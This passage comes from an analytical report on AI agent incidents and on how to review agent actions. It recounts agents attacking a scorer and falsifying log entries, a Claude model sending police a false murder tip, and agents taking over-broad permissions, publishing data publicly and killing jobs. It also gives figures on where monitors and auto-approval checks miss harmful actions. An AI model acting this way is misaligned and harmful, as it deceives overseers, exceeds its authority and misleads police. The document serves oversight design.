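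The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI's technical report stresses that they wanted to find solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think most wanted to understand the scorer. Both motives were common, but the difference matters for preventing another attack, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop an agent that already has the flag and is worried about how it will be graded.

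The reports disagree more seriously about the logs. OpenAI says the tampering it observed with records of actions did not affect the logs its graders and monitors see. The outside investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. The two reports may be describing different logs or different attempts, but neither explains the difference. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

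OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. That is better than no outside check, but CrowdStrike was working for the company whose conduct was in question.

### What companies should keep, and what the law requires

A year before the attack, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommended in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that companies keep complete logs, documentation of each model version, and details of the tools an agent used. For serious incidents, they also wanted investigators to have access to the version of the model involved. METR and Redwood had some of this.

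| What investigators need | What METR and Redwood had |
|---|---|
| Complete logs with times | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps and none with times for single actions |
| The same model version, to rerun the incident | No access |
| Records of how the model was trained and changed | Limited background, partly removed from the public report |
| The state of the tools before, during and after | A copy of the message board from 20 July, and other data on request |

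The recommendations seem sound, but this incident suggests two additions. Companies should keep a copy of the logs where agents can't reach it, since a complete log is of limited use if the agents can edit it. They should also record which agent wrote each message and which agents read it. The investigators had to reconstruct those links to connect the 1,300 transcripts.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also calls for records that let an outsider trace and verify the events that led to an incident. It warns that this is especially hard when many agents interact, and that fuller logs can conflict with users' privacy. Privacy was a smaller obstacle here because the agents were working on test tasks rather than for customers.

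They also ask when one incident ends and another begins, which affects any count of incidents. The May message boards, the takeover of the server in June, the attack on Hugging Face and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July could count as one incident or four. A database that records them as one incident gives them all together the same weight as a single agent's mistake.

The laws that Sidhu and colleagues review mainly require companies to report incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must report a "serious incident" within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face attack may not qualify.

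California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. The attack could more plausibly fall under the part about a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI could reply that its agents were trying to deceive a scorer rather than OpenAI itself.

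Duties to keep records are narrower. The AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but this requirement is unlikely to cover an internal hacking test, and the EU has postponed it. The European Commission can also demand documents and information from the makers of general-purpose models, but it can't obtain logs that a company never kept.

None of the reporting duties that Sidhu and colleagues describe would have required OpenAI to share its transcripts with METR and Redwood. The investigators had access because OpenAI invited them, and they got the transcripts that revealed the false entries when it invited them back.

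## Checking one agent action before it is carried out

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. It used the form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about open homicide cases, and claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe anyone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

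In an automated test, Haiku had to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026). It had extended its July search of hacking tests to other runs in which Claude could reach the internet (Rijo, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, 2026). It told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They had not noticed the tip before then because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false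 tip*, 2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and officials met Anthropic's representatives (Rosenberg, *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) also covers models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and got around a fee to reach data. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. For the tip, that was partly luck, because without the spam filter detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

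### What a reviewer would have needed to see

In less than a minute, a reviewer could have checked the message, the destination site and the task Anthropic had set. That would have given them enough reason to stop the tip, because a language model had not been on that street and nobody had asked it to contact the police.

A reviewer who saw only a request to submit a form would probably have allowed it. Checking the request against Anthropic's list of forbidden actions might not have helped either, since it is debatable whether a false tip counts as "destructive".

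By the end of August, Anthropic had software that could block an action during a test, end the task and alert a human. But it checked for models that probed or escaped their test environment, or unexpectedly got internet access. Haiku was meant to have internet access and filled in an ordinary form, so the software might well have let the tip through.

### What a warning means when harm is rare

Rijo points out that Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. Even if it did, those figures alone wouldn't be enough to decide whether one action should go ahead.

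Suppose 1 agent action in 10,000 is harmful. A *screen*, meaning software that checks each action before it happens, catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, we would expect these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

A flagged action is harmful about 0.9% of the time (90 out of 10,089), and an unflagged one about 1 time in 99,000. In general,

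P(harmful | flagged) = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)],

where b is the *base rate* (the share of all actions that are harmful), s is the share of harmful actions the screen catches, and f is the share of harmless actions it flags.

A flagged action is less than 1% likely to be harmful, even though the screen catches 90% of harmful actions. It is still 89 times as likely to be harmful as an unscreened action, but blocking every flagged action would stop about 111 harmless actions for each harmful one.

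The absence of a flag isn't enough to decide whether to carry out an action either, because the decision also depends on how bad the harm could be. A 1 in 99,000 chance of wiping a hospital's records may be worth worrying about, even though the same chance of losing an hour's work is not.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, given what is already known about it, L the size of the harm in money, and c the cost of a review, including the delay. Letting the action go ahead costs pL on average. Reviewing it costs c, if the reviewer always catches a harmful action and stops it in time. So the action merits a review if

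pL > c.

Suppose a review takes a person two minutes and costs $2. With the screen above, a flagged action is worth reviewing if the harm would be more than about $224, and an unflagged action only if it would be more than about $198,000.

We can apply this to a file edit that takes $5 worth of time to undo, a $20,000 payment to a new supplier, and a tip to the police. We assume a false tip wastes $10,000 of detectives' time, not counting the harm to anyone who falls under suspicion.

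| | Harm if wrong | Average loss if not flagged | Average loss if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | $5 | Under 1 cent | 4 cents |
| Payment | $20,000 | 20 cents | $178 |
| Tip to the police | $10,000 | 10 cents | $89 |

The file edit isn't worth reviewing even if the screen flags it, but a flagged payment is. By these figures, nobody should review the tip to the police unless the screen flags it, which seems clearly wrong.

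Using the overall rate for a very unusual action is a mistake, because most of the million actions are things like file edits, which provide little evidence about messages to the police. Once a reviewer knows that the message is an eyewitness account by a language model, p is close to 1 and the expected loss is close to $10,000.

Judging a message's content takes a review, but software can easily check where the message is going. If just 1 in 1,000 of the messages that agents send to the police were false, and each false one caused a $10,000 loss, the expected loss would be $10 per message, five times the $2 cost of a review. A company should then review all messages to the police, whether or not they are flagged. The same reasoning applies to payments to new suppliers if 1 in 1,000 of those is wrong.

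### Authority, target, reversibility and the source of the instruction

Whether an action should go ahead usually depends on four facts: whether the agent has the authority to take it, what or whom it affects, whether anyone can undo it, and who gave the instruction. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) illustrates the first three with three actions that an automated check blocked inside the company.

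In one case, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. The role would have worked, but it gave far more access than the employee had requested. There are also actions that the person giving the instruction can't authorize. Anthropic could let Haiku fill in forms as part of a test, but it had no authority to let anyone give the police false evidence.

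In another case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The report itself had not changed, so an auditor who looked only at its contents would have missed the problem. Checking the destination would also have revealed the attack by Claude Mythos 5, which published its malicious software in a public library.

The third action would have stopped processes across about 2,000 units of a computer cluster and destroyed training jobs that were using hundreds of processors. Whether someone can undo an action often depends on the circumstances. A command that discards a programmer's unsaved changes does no harm if there are none, so Anthropic's check now looks for unsaved changes first. A message is harder to take back. Anthropic could have told the police at once to ignore the tip, but only if Anthropic had known about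 the tip.

The source of the instruction matters because agents read webpages and documents that other people wrote. If a user asks an agent to pay a supplier, the payment is probably fine. If the request comes from a line hidden in an invoice, it is probably fraud, using an attack called *prompt injection*. Haiku's idea of sending a tip came from the page, which asked people with information to come forward, although nobody had planted an instruction for Haiku.

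### How carefully people approve an agent's actions

A human review helps only if the reviewer pays attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that over time these requests lead to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

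Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because if 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who rejected every harmful action and nothing else would approve 99.99%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which may mean that they read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

A better test is to show people something they should refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

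The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a programmer protecting a company's database would probably do better. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative. But even a reviewer who caught three times as many of the dangerous commands would miss most of them.

Many users also skip reviewing actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have switched them off at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

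This changes the rule for when to review. If a reviewer catches only a share r of harmful actions, a review saves rpL on average, so it is worthwhile if rpL > c. With r at 13.6%, reviewing the flagged $20,000 payment still saves $24 on average and costs $2. But if the testers' results are a guide, each needless request also makes the reviewer less likely to catch the next harmful action, so asking about a file edit has a downside beyond the two minutes it takes.

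### Letting software approve the actions

In August 2026 Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A second model checks Claude's actions and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review.

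Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 commands in the study. The testers approved 800 of those and refused only 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than auto mode alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, so those commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

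Auto mode also seems to have a weakness in how it returns decisions to the user. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, but the testers in the study approved 85% of the commands that auto mode would have blocked. Users might do much better if they knew why auto mode blocked a command, so the request should include the reason. Anthropic doesn't let users approve some actions in auto mode, such as sending secrets outside the company.

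The evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose which mode to use, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. In addition, a model graded the sessions.

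### Why one error rate can't cover every situation

How often auto mode misses a harmful action depends enormously on the test.

| Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic had made improvements | 7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 11% |
| Cases in which Claude did more than the user wanted | 17% |
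| Tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions | 81% |

The 17% comes from an earlier Anthropic test, described in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, in which auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. These are good figures, but if 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, only about 2% of the blocked actions would be harmful.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* on besthub.dev summarises the test with ambiguous instructions, run by researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. They gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 128 versions of four routine jobs, such as deleting old branches of a software project or restarting a service, and varied how clearly the user had said what to do. Of the 253 actions the model took, auto mode should have blocked 142 but blocked only 27 of those. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions.

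In that test, 55% of the actions auto mode blocked should have been blocked, but so should 56% of those it allowed, so a block was no useful evidence that an action was bad. This is an extreme case, because over half of the actions were bad and the instructions were deliberately unclear. But it fits the warning in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the check may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous or if it has too little information about the user's systems.

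More facts about the case can help the software as well as a human reviewer. After the first round of Apollo's attacks, Anthropic improved the check mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved auto mode caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

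A screen can also become less informative even if the screen itself doesn't change. If a new model takes harmful actions 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the chance that an action flagged by our invented screen is harmful rises from 0.9% to 48%. About 1 in 981 unflagged actions is then harmful, so the $20,000 payment is worth reviewing even without a flag.

Rates are enough to decide how to treat many similar actions if the harm from each is small and reversible, and the conditions match those in which the rate was measured. For example, a company can allow all file edits in a project with a good version history and check a random sample now and then to see whether the rate has changed. For high-stakes changes to systems that customers rely on, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

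### When many copies make the same mistake

An average failure rate also doesn't show how likely many agents are to fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending a false tip tonight. The expected number of false tips is 0.1. If the copies fail independently, the company will almost certainly see none or one. If they all share a fault that a particular situation triggers, there may instead be a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 false tips at once, which could overwhelm the police when an occasional false tip would not.

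Extra checks are less useful when they share the same mistakes. If three screens each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of harmful actions will get past all three. If the screens are copies of the same model and overlook the same actions, 10% may still get through.

Repeating the same attack can make test results look more certain than they are. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. If the 720 attempts against each model were independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.4%. But ten attempts at one attack may all fail for the same reason. If we count only the 72 different attacks, the rate could be as high as about 4%. The models also resisted nearly all of the attacks without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how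 much protection auto mode adds.

Anthropic says its new monitoring tools blocked every case in its October report, according to Rijo. Blocking those cases is a sensible minimum, but Anthropic already knew about them, so the result is weak evidence that the tools will block the next one. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that the tools work reliably.

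A review is more valuable when many copies of an agent share the fault it finds. Haiku's instructions did not rule out sending forms, so every copy with those instructions had the same gap. If 1,000 copies had been about to run with them, a reviewer who stopped one false tip could have corrected the instructions for all 1,000. Reviewing the first few actions of each new kind, such as the first form an agent is about to send to a government website, may therefore be worthwhile even when the expected harm from any one of them would not justify a review by itself.
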